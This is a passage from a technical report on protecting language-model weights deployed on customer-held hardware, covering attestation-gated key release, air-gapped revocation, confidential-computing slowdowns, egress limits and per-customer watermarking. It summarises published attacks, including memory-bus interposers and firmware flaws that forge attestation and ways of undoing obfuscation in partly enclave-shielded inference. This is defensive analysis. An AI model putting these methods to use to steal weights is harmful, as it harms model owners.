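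The seller can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each customer a different one. It can also log every request for a key and keep the key manager offline except when it expects a request. For example, a hospital that restarts its server once a month needs the key for only a few minutes each month, so the seller has reason to call the hospital if a request arrives at any other time.

The seller also has to revoke its approval of old images. If it finds a flaw in version 1 and releases version 2, but leaves the hash of version 1 on the approved list, a dishonest administrator can start version 1, pass attestation, receive the key and use the known flaw to read the weights. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

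### Conditions in a standard form

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a developer preview, is an attempt at a common format for release rules, which every seller and key service would otherwise have to write in its own way. It lets any compatible key broker enforce the conditions that a model's builder has signed.

Help Net Security describes an exchange close to NVIDIA's. The protected workload asks the broker for a single-use challenge, which serves as the nonce. The processor's attestation (and the GPU's, if the builder requires it) then ties the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key to one launch. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether those certificates have been revoked and whether the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the weights key so that only that launch can use it. If anything fails to match, it sends no key.

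The builder can revoke access later by changing what the broker accepts. But in this exchange, the broker checks for revocation when a workload requests the key, so a workload that already has the key may keep running until something makes it request the key again.

OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the standard, and the reference software passes all of them. This shows that the software makes the right decisions about artificial evidence, but not that a hospital's server would reject a forged GPU report. The tests use made-up certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs both the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program with a placeholder key, so it involves no enclave.

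OPAQUE also reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence, but it covers only those machines and comes from the company promoting the standard. Two independent builds of OPAQUE's software gave identical output across 5,948 files, which helps anyone checking that the program matches its source code but doesn't show whether the chips are secure. A seller would still need tests like NVIDIA's on the machine it plans to use.

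The standard also can't protect against a signing key extracted from a chip, because the broker receives a valid signature whether it comes from the chip or from someone using the stolen key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to the published research on physical attacks.

### Networks with no outside connection

Revoking a model key is harder on an air-gapped network, such as one in a defence ministry. On a connected site, the seller can disable the key remotely, and in NVIDIA's acceptance tests, decryption then fails the next time the virtual machine starts. On an air-gapped site, the key manager and verifier have to be inside the network, and the seller can reach them only through the customer's staff.

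To check the evidence, the verifier also needs up-to-date copies of the approved values for each GPU's firmware, the chip makers' certificates and their lists of revoked certificates. NVIDIA calls these files collateral and tells operators of air-gapped sites to store a copy in advance. If the collateral is missing or expired, attestation should fail before the broker releases any key.

Suppose the ministry's collateral expires after 30 days and the seller sends a new disc every ten days. If the chip's maker revokes a certificate the day after a delivery, the verifier will keep accepting it for at least nine days. If the ministry wanted to keep using the affected machine, it could extend the delay to 29 days by not loading new discs. The seller should therefore use the expiry date to estimate how long a revoked machine can keep getting the key.

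A shorter expiry period gives the seller more control but makes the ministry's service less reliable. With a three-day limit, the ministry could lose its model if the period ends during a public holiday and a power cut then restarts the server, because the server can't get the key again. A one-year limit makes this rare, but the seller may have to wait up to a year for a revocation to take effect.

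If the ministry runs the verifier on its own computer, an administrator can get around the expiry date by setting the clock back. To prevent this, the seller needs a clock that the customer can't change, or a device that counts each key release and stops after an agreed number.

None of this affects a server that never restarts, because it already holds the key in memory. The seller builds the guest image, so it can program the virtual machine to repeat attestation every week and erase the weights if it doesn't get a new approval. This makes the sale something like a lease, so the contract should mention it. A ministry that chose an air gap to be independent of its supplier may refuse, and the seller then has to treat delivery as permanent.

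The configuration that NVIDIA and Fortanix validated makes outgoing connections for attestation and keys, so it wouldn't work unchanged on an air-gapped network. Fortanix's on-premises version could work there, but it brings back the problem of the customer controlling the key manager.

### How much it slows the model down

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, attribute the slowdown mainly to slower exchanges between the processor and the GPU, which still calculates as fast as before. They work for Tinfoil, and the slowdown affects every answer the company sells. Normally the GPU reads data and commands straight from the processor's memory. In confidential mode it can't, so the processor encrypts everything and copies it to a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU reads it from there.

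On NVIDIA's Blackwell B300 chip, each instruction to start a GPU calculation took 7.4 microseconds without confidential mode and 26 with it. A model may need hundreds or thousands of these instructions per token. With 500, the extra time could add up to 9.3 milliseconds per token, almost half of the 20 milliseconds available to a model writing 50 tokens a second. Most inference software avoids this delay by recording the sequence of instructions on the GPU once and replaying it with a single command.

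NVIDIA and Tinfoil got very different results for complete models.

| Measured by | Chips | Model and inference software | Load | Output lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen 3.5 397B, SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1% to 7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B, vLLM | 8 requests, long texts | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B, vLLM | 8 requests, short texts | 22% |
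| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, vLLM | 32 requests, long prompts | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, vLLM | 1 request, short prompt | 48% |

Both teams ran the models in virtual machines protected by Intel TDX, with the same version of NVIDIA's driver. The main difference seems to be the inference software. NVIDIA had adapted SGLang to confidential mode, while vLLM, a popular free alternative, had no such changes. In one of the changes, a separate worker reads each finished token back from the GPU while the main program prepares the next step. Verma and Drean also found delays as low as about 1% with software that NVIDIA had adapted.

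These are vendors' own figures. Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test once per setting, so small differences between their results may be due to chance. NVIDIA sells the hardware, tested it with software it had tuned, and left an optional memory setting out of the unencrypted baseline, so a customer who normally uses that setting may see a larger drop. It also didn't test requests sent one at a time, which was the worst case in Tinfoil's results.

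That case matters for on-premises sales because a customer's own servers handle fewer requests than a public API, which combines requests from thousands of customers and so spreads the fixed overhead of each exchange over more work. A hospital with six doctors asking questions at night will have a loss near the bottom of the table unless its software is adapted. To make up for lost output, a customer needs 1/(1 − loss) times as many GPUs, which is 8% more for a 7.5% loss, 43% more for 30% and 92% more for 48%.

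Some common ways of speeding up a model work badly in confidential mode. Speculative decoding, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, adds exchanges between the processor and the GPU. On a single GPU, it raised the slowdown from roughly 21–26% to about 70%. The fast method of copying data to the GPU dropped from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11, slower than the ordinary method's 15. Loading a terabyte of weights therefore takes 67 seconds by the ordinary method and up to about four minutes by the fast one. The hospital would notice this delay only when it restarts the server.

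The slowdown is larger when a customer fine-tunes the sealed model. In Verma and Drean's tests, full fine-tuning lost 18% of its speed for Gemma 4 31B on eight H200 chips and 21% for Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, lost 32% and 30% respectively, because it does less arithmetic for a similar number of exchanges.

Verma and Drean also found that confidential mode slowed the newer Blackwell chips by a larger percentage than the older Hopper chips, partly because Blackwell encrypts more. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the GPUs constantly exchange partial results. The H200, a Hopper chip, sends these results unencrypted. Blackwell chips encrypt them, so the switch connecting the GPUs can no longer add up the results in transit and the GPUs have to do it themselves. Blackwell is the better choice for a seller worried about someone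 tampering with the server, despite the larger slowdown. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack of chips at close to normal speed.

The hospital also has to plan its hardware around the enclave. NVIDIA's validated server has eight GPUs with about 760 gibibytes of memory in total, which can hold a model with 500 billion weights at eight bits per weight but not at 16. In this configuration, the hospital can't divide one GPU between the sealed model and its other software. Its servers may also need a newer operating system, since the standard version of Ubuntu 24.04 lacks the software for hosting these virtual machines. Later releases include it.

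### What the customer can't see

The sealed virtual machine also gives the hospital reason to worry, because it would be sending patient records to software that the seller built and that hospital administrators can't inspect. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against a malicious image from the provider, so the hospital needs its own safeguards.

The simplest safeguard for the hospital's records is the network outside the virtual machine, which the hospital controls. The hospital can block every outgoing connection except those on an agreed list and pass all requests through its own gateway. If the key manager is in the same building, the virtual machine needs no outside connection, so it has no obvious way to send records to the seller. If the key manager is elsewhere, the virtual machine has to exchange encrypted messages with it, and the hospital can't read them. The hospital therefore has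 good reason to want the key manager in its building, while the seller has good reason to want it elsewhere. A neutral company that runs the key service is a reasonable compromise, because the virtual machine then connects to that company and not to the seller.

The hospital can also ask to inspect the software. NVIDIA thinks the parties usually don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key. It suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds for more demanding cases, especially where the code handles customers' data. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic say all parties must be able to audit the source code of the program in the enclave.

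They reason that the program only has to load a model, run it and return the answers. It shouldn't contain any of the seller's secrets, because the image isn't encrypted and anyone could extract them, so the seller loses little by publishing the program. Some sellers have valuable inference software, but a hospital that handles patient records has a good case for insisting on the stricter rule.

Even if the source code is safe, the seller could ship the hospital a program built from different code. A reproducible build lets the hospital check for this by compiling the published source code itself. If the build is fully reproducible, the hospital gets exactly the same file as the seller, with the same hash. It can then check the attestation report to confirm that the virtual machine is running that file. Red Hat calls this mutual attestation, because the seller checks the machine before releasing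 the key and the user checks it before sending any data. Where an exact rebuild isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or both sides can rely on a program that a third party built and checked.

The hospital may also want evidence of what the system did after it started. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a standard for this developed with companies including AMD and Intel. TRACE produces a signed record of which software ran, which rules applied, what types of data were involved and which tools an AI agent used. An auditor could use the record to check whether the hospital's rules were in force on a given day. The record relies on the same hardware as attestation, so a flaw that lets someone forge one could make the other unreliable too.

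Sealing the machine makes ordinary support harder for both the hospital and the seller. If the model starts giving strange answers, neither side's engineers can log in to look. They have to work from start-up logs, health signals and whatever test questions the hospital is willing to share.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* says the model provider doesn't see the inputs or outputs, so the provider can't search them for signs of distillation. It can build some limits into the guest image, such as a daily maximum number of tokens or a ban on returning logits. The customer can't remove these limits without changing the image's measurement and losing the decryption key. If the customer has the source code, it can see what the limits are before it signs.

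## How protection on customer-held hardware fails

When a hospital runs a sealed model on its premises, its staff can open the server case. Chip makers' guarantees don't cover that kind of access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about one attack on its server chips, classes such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason.

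The exclusion suits data centres, where the operator guards the building. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that many people use these chips to avoid trusting the operator. A seller who installs encrypted weights in a hospital uses the chips for the same reason.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that require physical access to exploit. In December 2025 it released fixes for one, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places the attack outside the company's threat model. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD refused to fix another. A seller therefore can't count on a patch after a physical attack.

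### Tapping the memory

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules, small boards that plug in near the processor. The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's data before sending it to the modules, so someone who taps the connecting wires sees only encrypted data. Chuang and colleagues showed that on current servers the encrypted data reveals enough to steal a key.

The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same place in memory always produces the same scrambled result. An observer can build a small dictionary by matching a few scrambled results to known values. When the processor signs an attestation report, it looks up table entries that depend on the private key. The researchers recognised these entries from their dictionary and worked out the key from a single signature. Earlier Intel chips for PCs didn't encrypt this way, but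 they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which a hospital's system administrator has.

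Researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with a fully trusted status. With a stolen key, they could sign any report. They then presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI software with no protection. The applications they tested hosted programming notebooks and a chatbot interface. They did not steal a commercial model, but a seller's key broker relies on the same kinds of evidence. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted data from other software, but it doesn't hide the data from a device attached to the memory wires.

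*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper device than earlier ones, a small board that takes minutes to install and costs $159 in parts, not counting design and assembly. Earlier devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. It makes the memory ignore selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor has no way to check its age.

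On Intel servers, the researchers used this to forge the attestation of a virtual machine they controlled. They also switched another virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. A hospital that switched the seller's virtual machine into debug mode could read the weights on their way to the GPU. A stronger Intel memory setting would prevent the switch to debug mode but not the forgery.

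Someone needs physical access to the server only once, to install the board, and the rest of the attack runs in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors, tampering during shipment, and access that the authorities compel as ways this could happen. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD servers is more limited, no simple software patch is possible, and Intel and AMD both consider the attack outside their threat models.

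### Breaking in with software alone

Some attacks need no access to the hardware. An AMD server processor has a separate security processor that sets up a table recording who may read each part of memory. The motherboard's firmware, the first software to run when the machine starts, configures some of the routes by which data reaches memory. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted, so the security processor has to check those settings.

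Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (*FABRICKED*, 2026) found that the security processor didn't check whether the firmware had locked the routes. They modified the firmware to leave the routes open, then diverted the security processor's writes so that the protective table never reached memory. The server still reported a successful start. They could then switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode in 1.6 milliseconds on average, and the change was undetectable from inside the virtual machine. They could also replace the measurement of a modified image with that of an approved one, and this worked every time.

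An attacker needs control of the motherboard firmware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A cloud company controls both, as does a hospital with its own server. Some motherboards reject modified firmware, but that safeguard is not part of AMD's protection. The researchers tested one current processor. They couldn't examine Intel's equivalent check because Intel doesn't publish it, though an earlier Google review looked for a similar weakness there and found none.

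AMD accepted responsibility for fixing this flaw. The researchers reported it on 3 August 2025, and the first patch came 115 days later. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and gives the minimum firmware version that a patched machine's attestation report should show. The seller has to add that minimum to its key-release rules. Otherwise a dishonest customer can leave out the patch and still receive the key.

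Other attacks remained possible after one was patched. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on the same routing system. The attack sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but important protections are never set up, and the attacker can again read memory and forge attestation reports. A separate attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software recover leftover data from inside an AMD processor, including data from protected virtual machines. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that SKYFALL, unlike Mior, doesn't forge attestation.

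The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD dated its first fixes for Skyfall and Mior 12 August, but planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, with fixes for embedded chips later. Server makers then have to pass the firmware on to their customers. A seller with AMD machines at customer sites should expect to raise its minimum firmware version several times a year, and to argue with customers who don't want to restart their servers each time.

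### Attestation from the wrong machine

Even genuine attestation evidence can come from the wrong machine. Most internet connections use TLS, a protocol that begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Several products put attestation inside this handshake so that a client can confirm in one step that its connection is private and that an approved enclave is at the other end.

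*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker between the client and the enclave can defeat this. The attacker passes the client's challenge to a real enclave, collects the real report and hands it to the client as its own. The client then encrypts its secrets for the attacker's machine. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for flaws, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection and found none strong enough.

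SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast among those affected. The flaw's official severity score is 7.5, higher than Fabricked's. The attack requires narrower conditions than the headlines suggested, at least for the product Cocos AI, where the attacker has to extract short-lived connection keys.

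Sardar and colleagues first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and Edgeless published a warning in July 2026. That same month, a draft standard that used the method was withdrawn by its writers. The researchers advise developers to attest after the handshake instead. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, objects in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that only one way of combining attestation with a connection has failed, and that attesting before sending any secrets avoids the problem. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this view, but it is close to the researchers' advice.

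A seller can avoid most of this by encrypting the weights key with the enclave's temporary public key, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. An attacker who only relays a report then can't decrypt the weights key. A broker that trusts the connection alone and sends the key without this encryption is exposed.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieved | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
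| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 of equipment inside the server; control of its operating system | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts and one short visit; control of the host software | Forged Intel attestation; readable memory | Outside both makers' threat models |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Forged AMD attestation; readable memory | Patches from November 2025 |
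| Mior, September 2026 | Control of the host software | Forged AMD attestation; readable memory | Fixes from August 2026, with more planned for December and later |
| Attestation relay, 2026 | A place between client and enclave; in Cocos AI, also short-lived connection keys | A client that trusts the wrong machine | Attest after the handshake |

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

A key broker releases the weights key based on a signed attestation report, without inspecting the hospital's server. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that contains the approved measurements, the newest firmware version, the broker's random number and their own public key. The signature is valid, so the broker encrypts the weights key to that public key. The thief can then decrypt the encrypted weights that the seller delivered.

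The safeguards from the normal procedure don't stop a thief who can sign reports. The random number prevents reuse of an old report, but the thief can sign a new one. The temporary key pair ties the weights key to whoever signed the report, who is now the thief. The broker's log shows an ordinary request from an approved machine.

The stolen key doesn't have to come from the hospital's server. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes how an attacker with the attestation key of any machine can redirect a connection to a compromised one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found attacks of this type in a method published by Intel. A hospital administrator could buy a second-hand server, extract its key at home and never touch the machine that the seller is watching. If 100,000 servers carry suitable chips and each owner has a 1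 in 100,000 chance of extracting a key and selling it, the chance that at least one key is for sale is 63%. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only if it finds out about the theft.

The seller can reduce this problem by recording the identity of each processor it has approved and having the broker refuse all others, which Chuang and colleagues call whitelisting. Keys stolen elsewhere are then useless, but the key of the hospital's own server still works, and the hospital has that server on its premises.

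So the list works well against outsiders and poorly against the customer. For a customer, the equipment is cheap next to a model worth millions, and DDRop's designs and code are public. The remaining barriers are the skill to use them and the fear of getting caught. A hospital has little use for stolen weights and a lot to lose, while a rival that buys a copy through a front company has a motive to extract the weights and a laboratory to do it in.

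### Cabinets, seals and location checks

If chip makers assume that someone guards the building, the seller can try to provide that security itself by putting the server in a locked cabinet in the customer's data centre, with the seller's own cameras and technicians. The customer then provides power and cooling but has no reason to open the cabinet. AWS does part of this when it operates AI Factories.

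The lock can only delay an attacker, because the customer controls everything around the cabinet. The cabinet also needs an alarm that erases the keys and shuts down the model when someone forces the door. DDRop takes minutes to install, so a cabinet that withstands half an hour and erases its keys at once is enough. The alarm needs a battery so that cutting the power doesn't disable it. These measures cause downtime for honest customers, who must wait for the seller's technician when a memory module fails and lose the model after a false alarm until someone resets it.

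Tamper-evident seals cost much less, but they only show afterwards that someone opened the case. If the seller inspects every 90 days, it learns of a break-in 45 days late on average, long after the thief has taken the weights. Seals help by deterring theft. By Stephenson and colleagues' formula for enclave providers, a $50 million penalty with a 10% chance of discovery deters thefts worth up to about $5.6 million. If seals raise the chance to 50%, that limit rises to $50 million.

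Servers also need to be sealed before they ship, because a thief could fit a device like DDRop before delivery. The seller, rather than the customer, should therefore buy the server, seal it at the factory or in its own workshop, and check the seals on delivery.

Location checks have become popular since TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain systems now verify that a machine is inside a known cloud company's data centre before trusting it. This suits a service that anyone can join with a server at home. When a model is sold to a hospital, a location check can prove at most that the server is in the hospital, which does not address the seller's concern that people there could use their physical access to extract the weights. The check is still worth having because it stops an outsider with a stolen key from collecting the weights somewhere else.

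Giving each customer a different weights key also limits what an attacker can decrypt with one stolen key. Secret, a blockchain system, kept the same master key in the enclave of every participating machine, so Chuang and colleagues obtained the key to the whole network by attacking a single machine. A seller that encrypts its model for 50 customers under one key takes the same risk.

Even with separate keys, the 50 files contain the same model, so a thief who has opened one doesn't need the others. Separate keys mainly help when somebody steals a key without the matching file, for instance from the key manager. To limit the damage when a thief gets both, the seller also has to make the contents differ. It might give each customer a version fine-tuned for that customer's work, which is worth less to anyone else, or mark each copy so that it can trace a leak.

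### Scrambling the GPU's memory

Weights are in the GPU's own memory most of the time. Even confidential computing leaves them unencrypted there, because decrypting them for every token would be too slow. Someone who probes that memory directly, or gets past the firmware that guards it, can read the weights.

Memory traffic is also easy to interpret, because inference software stores a model in long, orderly blocks and reads them repeatedly in the same order. Jain and colleagues cite research that rebuilt a neural network exactly by recording unprotected traffic between a processor and its GPU. Other researchers copied GPU memory over that connection when it was idle, without interrupting the model.

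CloakLM, a system built by Jain and colleagues, makes a model's weights harder to copy and reassemble in three ways. It limits traffic between the processor and the GPU, which slows copying. It shuffles the weights within and between layers, so the sequence in which the GPU reads them no longer matches the model's structure. It also scatters the blocks across physical memory. The inference software uses a map to find everything and runs at close to normal speed, but someone who copies the raw memory gets fragments without the map.

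Jain and colleagues say their aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they exclude an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware. Their typical user is a model company that rents machines, controls the software on them and worries about neighbours and technicians. They don't cover a hospital that administers its own server, because its administrator can read the map.

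The map of where each block went is also small. A one-terabyte model split into two-megabyte blocks has 500,000 blocks, and listing their locations takes about 1.2 megabytes. The secrecy of the whole model depends on that list.

Running CloakLM inside the sealed virtual machine would hide the map from the administrator. The scrambling would then add protection only when a thief can read the GPU's memory but not the virtual machine's. Confidential computing does leave this gap, and the software adds little overhead, so a seller with valuable weights may want both. But the seller shouldn't rely on the scrambling to stop a customer who has already broken into the virtual machine.

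### Slowing the file's exit

A language model's weights are far larger than anything else it sends out, so a limit on outgoing data can slow their theft without blocking normal use. Copying out a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. The table also gives times for a four-bit version and for a file one-tenth the size, as RAND advises defenders to assume.

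| Limit on outgoing data | Full file, 1 terabyte | Four-bit version, 250 gigabytes | A tenth, 100 gigabytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9.3 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | 250 days | 100 days |

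Legitimate use fits within low limits on outbound data. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a hospital that generates 20 million tokens a day sends out about 80 megabytes. A limit of one gigabyte a day leaves more than ten times that for formatting and encryption. Some inference software wraps every token in its own message of a few hundred bytes, which could use up the allowance, but sending tokens in groups avoids this. Images, backups and logs need far more room, so they should leave by a route that doesn't touch the machine with the weights.

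A limit on transfer speed helps only if somebody reacts to the leak. At one megabit per second, a thief who goes unnoticed for ten days can copy the 100 gigabytes that RAND worries about. Monitoring the daily total works better than monitoring the speed, because a server that normally sends 80 megabytes a day stands out when it starts sending a gigabyte a day.

A customer that controls the equipment enforcing the limit can bypass it. A hospital administrator can change the setting, connect the server to another port, or copy the data to a disk and carry it out. The limit therefore helps against an intruder who breaks in over the internet, if the hospital is honest, or an employee without access to the network equipment. For the limit to work against the hospital itself, the device that enforces it has to be inside the seller's cabinet.

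Encrypted delivery weakens the limit further. The hospital already has the whole encrypted file on its disks and probably in its backups. A thief with a copy of that file needs only the 32-byte key, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at one megabit per second. The hospital should therefore keep the encrypted file out of its ordinary backups, so that an intruder who steals the key still has to move the large file past the limit.

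### Phones and other small devices

A model shipped in a phone app may reach millions of people, each with physical access to the phone that runs it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 popular apps and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 41% left the model unprotected in the app's package. The researchers used simple methods to extract the model from two thirds of the protected apps they tested, usually by waiting until the app decrypted it in memory.

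An enclave would avoid that moment, but small devices have little protected memory, and an enclave on the main processor can't use the phone's faster AI chips. Developers have therefore run only part of the work inside the enclave. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026), early designs kept only the most sensitive layers inside, which left the other layers exposed and the fast chip idle while the enclave worked.

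Later designs store all the weights outside the enclave in scrambled order and keep the correct order inside it. The enclave also adds random noise to the numbers it sends out, so that an observer can't work out the order by comparing them. For example, suppose one unit of a network has weights 2 and 1 and inputs 3 and 2, so its correct output is 8.

1. The developer stores the weights outside the enclave in the wrong order, as 1 and 2.
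2. The enclave adds the noise 5 and 4 to the inputs, which gives 8 and 6, and swaps them to match the weights, which gives 6 and 8.
3. The fast chip calculates 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22.
4. The enclave subtracts the noise's effect on the result, 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 14, and gets 8.

A real layer has thousands of weights to reorder, and a thief who copies them without the order has a useless model. The noise adds the most computation, because calculating its effect in step 4 takes as many multiplications as the original task. For a layer with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the size in Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, that is 59 million multiplications. Handing the task over would therefore save the enclave no multiplications, and the enclave would also have to load the layer's weights.

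Designers therefore took a shortcut by having the enclave prepare a few sets of noise before the model runs and store each with its effect. For every request, the enclave mixes the sets in random proportions and mixes their stored effects in the same proportions. With ten sets, mixing takes about 184,000 multiplications instead of 59 million.

That shortcut breaks the scheme, because mixtures of a few sets of noise aren't really random. Suppose the enclave has stored only the noise 5 and 4 and uses random multiples of it. An observer who knows these proportions can multiply the first masked number by 4 and the second by 5, then subtract. The noise cancels, leaving a result that depends only on the true inputs. If those are 3 and 2, the masked inputs are 8 and 6, and the result is 32 − 30 = 2. With three times as much noise, the masked inputs are 18 and 14, and the result is still 72 − 70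 = 2.

With ten sets of noise and thousands of inputs, nearly all such combinations are free of noise. Saini and colleagues collect many requests to work out which directions the noise occupies, then use the remaining directions to recover the secret order. In TransLinkGuard, the design they attacked, the fast chip has already calculated the unmasked inputs, so the attacker can compare the masked inputs with them.

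An attack recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion weights. It works even if the enclave is perfect, so better chips wouldn't stop it. Using new noise for every request would stop it, but that brings back the 59 million multiplications.

Soter and TSQP mix test calculations with known answers into the work they send out, to catch a device owner who tampers with the results. They take the same shortcut of building these tests from a small stored set, so Saini and colleagues could identify the tests and tamper with everything else.

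Most other attacks on partial shielding compare the scrambled weights with a known public model. A seller who fine-tuned an open model for a phone app is vulnerable to these attacks, because anyone can download the original for free and fine-tuning may have barely changed most of the weights. This seller has less to lose than one who trained a model from scratch, but scrambling also gives them less protection.

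Research on defending models that run on devices has concentrated on theft but hasn't solved it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on such models, published between 2019 and 2025. About half of the defence papers were about the model as intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, which no defence paper in the review addressed. These counts don't measure how well the defences work, and the review notes that many studies have got around the isolation that devices provide.

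The smallest devices have the fewest ways to protect a model. An earlier survey found that masking and obfuscation require too much computing for the microcontrollers in sensors and appliances. These devices can still use secure boot, which lets them start only approved software. Secure boot makes tampering harder, but the weights still sit in the device's memory. A company that sells a camera with a model inside should price it as if a competitor will buy one and extract the model.

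## Marking copies so that a leak can be traced

A seller can add a different fingerprint to each customer's copy of the weights before delivery, so that if a copy leaks despite the locks and encryption, the seller can try to trace it to that customer. A fingerprint is a secret pattern in the weights, or a secret behaviour the seller can test for, that identifies a model or one customer's copy of it.

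### The Mistral leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, people guessed that it came from Mistral, a French AI company, because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and its name looked like a contraction of "Mistral quantized". It was also surprisingly good for a model from an unknown developer, and came close to GPT-4 on one test.

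Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Mistral did little about the leak in public. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to have the model removed. Mensch only commented under the listing that the poster "might consider attribution". Removal would probably have failed. When a Hugging Face user asked for the model to be taken down in the thread *Ethical issue(s)*, another replied that he would upload it again himself.

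Mensch didn't explain what the watermark was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether Mistral used it to find the employee. Mistral had so few early customers that it could have found the source by asking them. The leak is therefore weak evidence that marking helps trace a source.

### Four kinds of fingerprint

The seller can hide a pattern in the weights during training. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) does this with small image classifiers. Each customer gets a secret direction, a list of numbers, and an extra term in the training objective pulls the 73,728 weights of one layer towards it. To read the mark, the seller measures how closely the leaked layer lines up with each customer's direction. The result is about 1 for the customer whose copy leaked and about 0 for the others.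 The seller needs the weights to do this, so it can't test a suspected copy that is available only through an API.

Training a separate language model for every customer would cost far too much. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, avoid this by training a set of small weight adjustments once and adding a different selection to each copy. Their method works through the router of a mixture-of-experts model, which assigns each token to experts. Each customer gets a code of 16 symbols with four possible values each, and the set has one adjustment for each value at each position, or 64 in total. A secret phrase at the start of a prompt activates the adjustment for one position in the code, and that adjustment steers the router towards one of four reserved experts. The seller identifies the symbol by checking which expert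 the router picked.

The change of expert also slightly alters the model's answers, so a seller with only API access can assemble candidate copies and look for the one whose answers best match the suspect's. In 234 of 240 trials, 128 short text answers were enough to recover the whole code. The mark also survived ordinary changes to the model. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the symbols from the router after fine-tuning, and at least 84% through an API after cutting the marked weights to four bits. Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts reduced the share readable from the router to 69–77%, but a direct comparison with the seller's original weights still recovered every symbol.

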